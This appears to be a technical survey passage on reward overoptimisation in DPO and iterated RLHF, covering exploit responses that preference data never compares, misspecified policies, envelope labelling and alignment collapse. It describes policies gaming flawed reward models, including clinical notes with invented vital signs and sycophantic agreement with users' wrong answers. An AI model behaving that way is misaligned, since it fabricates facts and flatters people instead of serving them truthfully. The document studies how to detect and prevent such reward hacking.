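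## Do methods that skip the separate reward model avoid the problem?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. But it still fits a reward, which it expresses through the policy's own probabilities. Solving the tilted-policy formula, π = π₀ exp(r/β)/Z, for the reward r gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term is the policy's implicit reward. Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. Putting the implicit rewards into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

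−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x)]).

DPO learns labellers' biases just as a reward model does. If labellers choose agreement over correction 60% of the time, the implicit reward is higher for agreement by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

### Responses that nobody compared

The loss for each comparison depends only on the probabilities of the two responses compared. Suppose that, in the crashing-program example, labellers compare the good response A with the ordinary response B many times but never see the exploit C. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when the odds of A against B are e times their base value, or about 1.18 to 1. As long as A and B keep those odds, the loss is the same whatever the probability of C.

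| Share of C | Share of A | Share of B | Average DPO loss | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 46% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 54% | 45% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 27% | 23% | 0.58 | −0.23 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.58 | −0.85 |

In the last row, C's implicit reward is 7.2 higher than B's. Two-stage training, which fits a reward model first, has no data on C either. But its reward model would have to make an equally large error to produce the same policy, because the KL penalty applies to every response the policy gives. If the reward model scored C only 2 points above B, C would get less than 5% of the probability. In DPO, by contrast, β affects training only through the compared pairs.

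In practice, C's probability depends on how the network generalises. If each response had its own parameter, gradient training would leave C at about 1.1%. With shared parameters, a step that makes B less likely can make C more likely.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed this with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. They first trained it to imitate a preferred sequence, then applied DPO and two similar methods to a single comparison. All three methods made the compared sequences less likely and gave substantial probability to some sequences outside the data.

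### Win rates that rise and fall

The same researchers looked for overoptimisation in language models trained to summarise Reddit posts. They used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of β and three loss functions: DPO, IPO (a squared loss) and SLiC (a hinge loss). GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries in the dataset.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the base policy grew. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its base policy and overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model overoptimised little or not at all under IPO.

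Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the win rate with the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for the gold score in RL, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as d grows than that it follows this formula.

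Longer summaries were one possible cause of the decline, because DPO tends to exaggerate labellers' preference for length. Adding a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training changed the win rate at each KL divergence but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. At small divergences, the corrected model did worse than the standard one.

The usual training statistics were of little use for detecting the problem. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implicit reward ranked responses had no clear relationship to the win rate. The probability of the preferred responses also fell during training, but this is not necessarily a sign of failure, and win rates at first rose as it fell. If the base policy has already learned to imitate the preferred responses, their average log(π/π₀) is roughly minus the KL divergence of π₀ from π, so it must fall as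 π moves away from π₀.

Since GPT-4 judged all the summaries, its biases could have shifted the peaks. Tests with known answers avoid this problem. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro. Overall accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1%, but it fell from 38.1% to 32.6% in history and from 27.3% to 23.6% in law. These results show that DPO can damage particular abilities, but they don't show whether accuracy peaked earlier in training.

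### When the policy cannot express the true reward

DPO has another weakness that unlimited data would not fix. The policy's parameters determine its implicit reward, so a network with limited capacity may be unable to express the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then fits the expressible reward whose predicted choices are closest to the labellers', weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data.

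Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2 (best), 1 (good) and 0 (bad). The base policy gives each equally often. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of the best, good and bad responses are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so making the good response more likely makes the best one less likely. The table shows the result at β = 1 when nearly all the comparisons are between one pair of responses.

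| Pair that dominates the data | θ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad | 1 | 0.85 |
| Best and good | −0.5 | 1.20 |
| Best and bad | −2 | 1.75 |

In the first row, DPO correctly learns that the good response is better than the bad one, but this lowers the probability of the best response and leaves the true reward below the base policy's 1. Two-stage training with the correct reward would give θ ≈ −1 and a true reward of 1.42, whichever pair dominated. The policy in the last row exceeds 1.42 only by moving further from the base policy than the KL penalty justifies.

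The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward. It allows only offsets that would not change the two-stage solution near the base policy. In the example, the good and best responses must share an offset, while the bad one can have its own. If every pair appears sometimes, the offsets correct for the mismatch and θ is −0.5. The guarantee covers only strong KL penalties, which keep the policy close to the base. In the MMLU-Pro test, AuxDPO scored 39.3% and DPO scored 27.1%.

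### Which route wins?

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare methods with and without a separate reward model more generally. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measure performance as the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy class includes the best policy | Policy class is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class includes the true reward | Equal | Two-stage training is at least as good |
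| Reward class is too small | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

If both classes are too small but can express exactly the same rewards, the two routes give the same policy.

Two-stage training can do worse than DPO when the reward class is too small. Suppose two responses are worth 1 and a third is worth 0, but the reward model must score the third at the average of the other two. The best fit gives all three the same score, so two-stage training leaves unchanged a base policy that chooses each response equally often, and its average true reward stays at 0.67. DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches 0.84 at β = 1. If the restriction applies to the policy instead, DPO stays at the base policy, while two-stage training improves on it when the KL penalty is weak enough.

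Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is usually harder than the reward model's. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy must choose each token according to the rewards of all possible continuations, weighted by their probability under the base policy. Even a simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. However, developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, which favours DPO.

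Experiments comparing two-stage training with DPO used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with an existing reward model as the true reward and parts of the networks frozen to limit their capacity. Two-stage training did better when only the policy was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. DPO received new preference comparisons during training in these experiments, but they did not make up for a limited policy.

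In theory, two-stage training generally does better than DPO when data are scarce. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear, up to normalisation, in d_P features. With n comparisons, the statistical error is of order √(d_R/n) for two-stage training and d_P/(βn) for DPO. Choosing β to balance DPO's statistical error against the loss from the KL penalty gives DPO an error of order √(d_P/n). If the policy needs 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO then needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same error. Both bounds also grow when the data cover the features poorly. Nika and colleagues agree that too small a reward class hurts two-stage training by adding an error that more data cannot remove. DPO can shrink its corresponding error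 by lowering β as the data grow.

Shi and colleagues find a gap even when both models have the same number of features, d. If the reward depends on only k of them, a reward model trained on n comparisons can reach a squared error of order k log d/n in their two-token example, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the ratio is about 14, ignoring constants. However, the lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least about d², or a million comparisons here, so it doesn't cover cases where data is scarce. The reward model's faster rate also requires a search over sets of features that is impractical for large d. For a practical estimator, the paper proves only a rate of √(k log d/n), which is slower than d/n when n is that large.

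Their experiments give more direct evidence about small datasets. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, an advantage that appeared as the data shrank.

### Adding a supervised loss

A simple way to stop probability from drifting to unseen responses is to reward the policy for imitating seen ones. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add a supervised loss to DPO:

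DPO loss − ηβ × (average of log π(y | x) over baseline responses).

η sets the weight of the added supervised loss, and the baseline responses are usually the preferred ones in the data. In the crashing-program example, moving probability from C to A and B while keeping their ratio fixed leaves the DPO loss unchanged and lowers the supervised loss. The combined loss is therefore lowest when C has zero probability, however small η is. Minimizing it would remove C even if C were an excellent response that nobody had compared with others.

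The supervised loss comes from a form of pessimism. The ideal method evaluates each policy with a reward function that fits the comparisons well but makes that policy look poor relative to the baseline. It then selects the policy that does best under this evaluation.

1. Swap the order, so that the opponent picks the reward first and the policy responds. The best response is the tilted policy, whose penalised reward is β log Z.
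2. Subtract the baseline's average reward, written as β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. The log Z terms cancel.
3. Apart from a constant, what remains is −β times the average log-probability of the baseline responses, which is the supervised loss.

Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal method's regret shrinks as 1/√n against any policy that the data cover well. As with χPO, the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The guarantee applies to the practical loss only if swapping the order in the first step doesn't change the result. To ensure this, they assume a convexity condition, which holds, for example, if the average of any two allowed reward functions is also allowed.

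For example, suppose the data cannot distinguish between two possible reward functions. One gives X a reward of 1 and Y a reward of −1, and the other reverses them. A safe response is worth 0.5 under both. If the policy commits first, it chooses the safe response. If the opponent commits first and can pick only one of the two functions, the policy chooses X or Y, and may earn −1 if the other function is the true one. If the opponent can also pick the average of the two functions, under which X and Y are both worth 0, the policy chooses the safe response again.

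Huang and colleagues object that large language models do not satisfy such a convexity condition, because a network of the same size may be unable to express the average of two networks' implicit rewards. They prove that without convexity, DPO with a supervised loss can fail even when the data cover a good policy well. The guarantee for χPO does not require convexity.

In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 rated the combined method's responses above plain DPO's 56% and 54% of the time. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so the uncertainty is about 4 points and neither result clearly differs from an even split. The combined method also scored slightly higher on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. It kept the probability of preferred responses higher during training, but the supervised loss directly trains for this, so it is weak evidence of less overoptimisation.

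## Where should new human labels be collected?

The methods so far mostly work with a fixed set of comparisons. A developer who can pay for more labels can instead look for responses that the reward model misjudges and correct its scores. This is usually done with iterated RLHF, in which people compare responses from the latest policy, and the developer retrains the reward model on their choices and then trains the policy against the new reward model. New labels repeat any bias that the labellers share, and even perfect labellers can correct the reward model's errors only on the responses they see.

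### Why labels on current outputs miss exploits

In the crashing-program example, the base policy produces the exploit, C, 1% of the time, so a sample of ten labelled responses omits it about 90% of the time. After training at λ = 3, C makes up 38% of responses, and a sample of ten omits it less than 1% of the time. Iterated RLHF finds the exploit only after the developer has trained a bad policy.

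Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues found in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) that labels on the trained policy's responses are less useful when the reward model overrates several responses by different amounts. In one of their simulations, four bad responses share 1% of the base policy's probability. Each has a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, while good responses score 0. At λ = 2, training multiplies the odds of the response scored 8 over the one scored 5 by about 400, so the trained policy gives the response scored 8 almost every time. Labels on its responses left a regret of at least 3.4, compared with about 4 before any correction.

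Further rounds would find the other exploits one by one if all four are equally likely under the base policy, each round corrects the most common one, and training restarts from the base policy each time.

| Exploits corrected | Share of bad responses after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.1% |

The first correction barely helps, because the second exploit replaces the first. If the developer discarded old labels after each round, the first exploit could also return.

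### Labelling what the policy might become

Dandapanthula and colleagues choose the labels before the final training run. They draw responses from a labelling distribution ρ, obtain their true rewards, correct the reward model and then train the policy once. If r̂ is the corrected reward, they prove that

regret ≤ (λ/2) × C_ρ × Var_ρ(r* − r̂).

Regret here is the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective, computed with the true reward. The variance measures the error that remains after the correction. C_ρ measures worst-case coverage against ρ instead of the base policy. It is the largest ratio of any response's probability under a possible end policy to its probability under ρ. The possible end policies are the tilted policies for all rewards on the straight line from r̂ to r*.

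1. The regret equals 1/λ times the KL divergence from the policy tilted towards r̂ to the policy tilted towards r*.
2. That divergence is λ² times a weighted sum of the error's variance under the policies along the line. The weights add up to ½.
3. Under each of those policies, the variance is at most C_ρ times the variance under ρ.

The developer does not know r*, so the analysis covers every reward within a set distance of the current reward model. For each response y, let π̄(y) be the highest probability that any policy resulting from these rewards gives it. The envelope distribution, π̄ rescaled to sum to 1, minimises the worst-case coverage. For any distribution ρ, the largest value of π̄/ρ is at least its average under ρ, which is the sum of π̄ over all responses. The envelope reaches this lower bound because it makes the ratio the same for every response.

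For example, suppose training could produce only a policy that always responds with A or one that always responds with C. Labelling A and C equally often gives a worst-case coverage of 2, while labelling responses from the base policy, 1% of which are C, gives 100.

The variance also depends on ρ, and the envelope does not minimise the variance. The envelope minimises the whole bound only if the variance is replaced by its largest possible value.

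The envelope has a simple formula. Let p be the probability of y under a trial policy trained against the uncorrected reward model. Then

π̄(y) = p / [p + (1 − p) exp(−λs)],

where s is the most that an allowed correction can raise y's reward relative to the other responses. The formula favours responses that the trial policy rarely gives. In the crashing-program example at λ = 3, with limits just wide enough to include the true reward, A, B and C each get about a third of the labels. Labels on the trial policy's own responses would also find C, but they could miss a good response that the reward model underrates and the trial policy has therefore abandoned.

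### One good response and 100 bad ones

Dandapanthula and colleagues compare the labelling methods in a model with one good response and K bad ones. The good response has a true reward of 0 and the bad ones −1, but the reward model gives the bad ones a positive score, γ. The base policy produces a bad response with probability ε, and each bad response is equally likely.

With K = 100 and ε = 0.01, each bad response has a base probability of 1 in 10,000. The theorem shows that after about 7,100 labels on base-policy responses, there is at least a 95% chance that 12 or more exploits remain uncorrected, and on average 49 do. If λγ = 10, even 12 are enough for the trained policy to give a bad response 96% of the time. About 1,540 envelope labels find all 100 exploits with 95% probability, after which training makes bad responses rarer than under the base policy.

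No labelling distribution can give this guarantee with only about 70 labels. This lower bound and the number of labels the envelope requires both grow as K log K, so the envelope is optimal up to a constant factor, which could be about 20 here.

The result assumes strong optimisation. In this example, λγ must be at least 4.6, the value at which training on the uncorrected reward gives bad responses half the time. The envelope result also assumes that λ times the size of the allowed corrections is at least 5.3, so tighter limits on the corrections require stronger optimisation.

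The model also assumes that a label corrects only the response it is attached to. Real reward models generalise, so fewer labels may be enough. If a label on any one of the 100 exploits corrected them all, about 300 base-policy labels or five envelope labels would give the same 95% assurance. The envelope would still need far fewer labels, but collecting enough from the base policy would be feasible.

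The general regret guarantee also requires the true reward to be close to the current reward model. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically cannot verify this.

### Clinical notes and sycophancy

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on clinical notes written from transcripts of medical visits. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the notes, and an 8-billion-parameter one scored how complete they were. This judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, even invented ones. It gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and several other figures, although the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal.

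GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true reward in place of a physician. A second GPT-5.6 model rewrote the judge's scoring rules after seeing eight labelled notes from either the base policy or the envelope. The researchers then trained the policy with DPO against each revised judge.

| Policy | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
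| Base-policy labels, 128 updates | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Envelope labels, 128 updates | 0.658 | 1.0% |

The main benefit was avoiding harm, since quality hardly rose above its starting level. The two trained policies were almost equally good after 32 updates, so the choice of labels mattered only with longer training. The base-policy labels led to rules against unsupported claims, but those rules only capped or reduced the score for invented vital signs, while the envelope labels led to a score of zero.

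In a second experiment, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model chose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and it was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting the model at λ = 4 towards a judge that the researchers had instructed to reward agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 base-policy labels left the rate above 33%, while 256 envelope labels lowered it to 2.1%. Finding all 116 answers to the 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy.

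These experiments are better evidence against labelling only base-policy responses than for the envelope's exact formula. Labelling the trial policy's responses directly, without reweighting, gave clinical results that were at least as good after 64 updates. Quality was 0.680, compared with 0.666 for the envelope, and 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope. However, 17 of the 24 notes selected by each method were the same. In the trivia task, direct labelling left an error rate of 4.8% after 256 labels. The envelope had a large advantage only in the simulation where the learned reward overrated some exploits more than others.

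### When the policy shapes its own reward model

In iterated RLHF, the policy's responses become training data for the reward model that will score it next. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ignoring this influence can make the policy drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. By the time new labels correct those scores, the policy may have moved to other responses that the reward model has not learned to judge. They call a lasting failure of this kind alignment collapse.

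One analysis treats training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then fits the data that the policy produces. The full gradient of the policy's objective has two parts. The first is the standard policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, which ordinary training leaves out, measures how a change in the policy would alter the reward model's parameters and, through them, the policy's future reward.

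The proposed fix, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of it. In the simplest case, where the reward model learns from numerical ratings, each response's reward becomes

r̂ − c × (r̂ − r*) × G,

where c sets the strength of the correction and G is the squared size of the gradient of the response's score with respect to the reward model's parameters. G is large when a single training step can change the score a lot. Suppose c = 0.5 and G = 1. An exploit with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1 drops to 0.5, while a good answer worth 1 on both measures stays at 1.

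The protection comes partly from the approximation, which counts only how training on a response changes that response's own score. The exact formula also counts changes to other responses' scores, so a policy that looks ahead could still get a bonus for making the reward model overrate its other responses, rather than for pursuing the true reward.

The correction also depends on r*, which developers do not have. A practical version estimates it from how the reward model's scores changed in its latest update. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the response was probably overrated and may still be overrated.

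Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, with another Llama model supplying the preferences. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat standard iterated RLHF in 63.2% of comparisons on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. That version had an unfair advantage because it used those preferences to select responses, while the standard method did not. The practical version won 54.6%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Each figure comes from one training run, so the practical version's gain is uncertain.

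Two simpler changes also worked in a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model. Enlarging the network mostly eliminated the collapse. Keeping all earlier data let standard training approach the best policy, but keeping only the latest 500 samples did not reliably help. The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction, but this was false at all 81 points the researchers checked during training.

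### Are exploits useful training data?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of the same feedback loop in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, arguing that a policy learning to exploit a reward model produces the examples from which the reward model can learn most. They prove that a step that raises the proxy reward also raises the reward model's training loss, and so produces harder examples, if optimisation exposes the reward model's errors, the loss responds to those errors, and the KL penalty does not outweigh the effect. The first two conditions already assume much of the conclusion.

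The SAVE method uses no new human labels. The reward model learns to predict the average score for each prompt, treats responses well above that average as good and those well below it as bad, and trains itself to separate the two groups further. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Training policies with the improved reward model raised their win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 30.2% to 33.9%.

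SAVE can make existing judgements more consistent, but it cannot detect when a high score is wrong. In the crashing-program example, C scores well above average, so SAVE would count the exploit as a good response and could raise its score further. The clinical results are consistent with the argument that optimised policies produce informative responses, since a few labels on such responses were enough to reveal the judge's error. Those labels came from a separate source of true rewards, which SAVE lacks.

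### Guarantees for learning online

Online learning theory studies how quickly a policy improves when it receives new labels throughout training. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse the simplest approach. In each round, the learner fits a reward function to all the ratings so far, samples a response from the tilted policy for that function and receives a rating for it. With T rounds, N candidate reward functions and an allowed failure chance of δ, the total regret is at most of order

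λ e^(2λ) × log T × log(NT/δ).

The average regret per round therefore shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. The learner doesn't need to seek out uncertain responses, because the KL penalty keeps every response's probability from falling too far. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response is more than e^(2λ) times as likely under one tilted policy as under another, so ratings from earlier rounds remain informative about later policies.

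This factor reaches about 22,000 at λ = 5. When the penalty is weak, methods that add a bonus for uncertain responses have better guarantees. The paper extends its results to pairwise comparisons, but it always assumes that the true function is among the candidates. Its guarantees therefore don't cover a reward model that cannot represent the true reward, as in the collapse simulation.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives guarantees for training that collects comparisons in batches, assuming that rewards are linear in known features. New comparisons reduce the need for a fixed dataset that covers every response. The online method uses two policies: one maximizes the current reward estimate, and the other explores by producing variants of the first policy's responses for comparison. A practical version repeats DPO on new comparisons,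 always measuring the KL penalty from the original base policy. In the paper's experiments with language models, this version outperformed ordinary DPO.

### What extra rounds gain and cost

Wolf and colleagues measured overoptimisation over four rounds of RLHF, using a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. When each round restarted from the base policy, the gold score at KL divergences beyond about 200 nats fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

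Pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from the base each time gave the best results. Continuing from the previous round's policy gave the worst. After that policy overoptimised in the second round, its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward model had received new data. When each round started from a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights, runs recovered gradually unless they had overoptimised badly.

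Each extra round requires new labels and another policy training run. Pooling data across rounds also increases the compute needed to train the reward models. If every round adds one batch of the same size, four rounds of pooling process ten batches, compared with four if the developer uses only the latest data. With the larger proxies, an ensemble of the reward models from all the rounds nearly matched pooling, but it requires running several reward models during policy training.

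Envelope sampling needs only one trial policy and one final policy, but each sample can take many draws to obtain. The simplest method draws responses from the trial policy and rejects most of the common ones. In simulations at λ = 2 with only five possible responses, it needed about 240,000 draws per accepted response when the exploits were equally overrated, and 13 million when they were not. In the clinical experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the limits so that the method would accept about 80% of draws, which kept the envelope close to the trial policy. They also trained a model to produce envelope samples directly, which worked in small simulations, but they have not yet shown that this works for language models.

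To decide whether another round of labelling is worthwhile, a developer can check how often new labels contradict the reward model on the current policy's responses. The result applies only to the optimisation strength used to train that policy. In the example with four exploits, a policy trained at λ = 2 after three corrections gives bad responses 5% of the time, but training at λ = 4 with the same reward model would raise that to about 50%.
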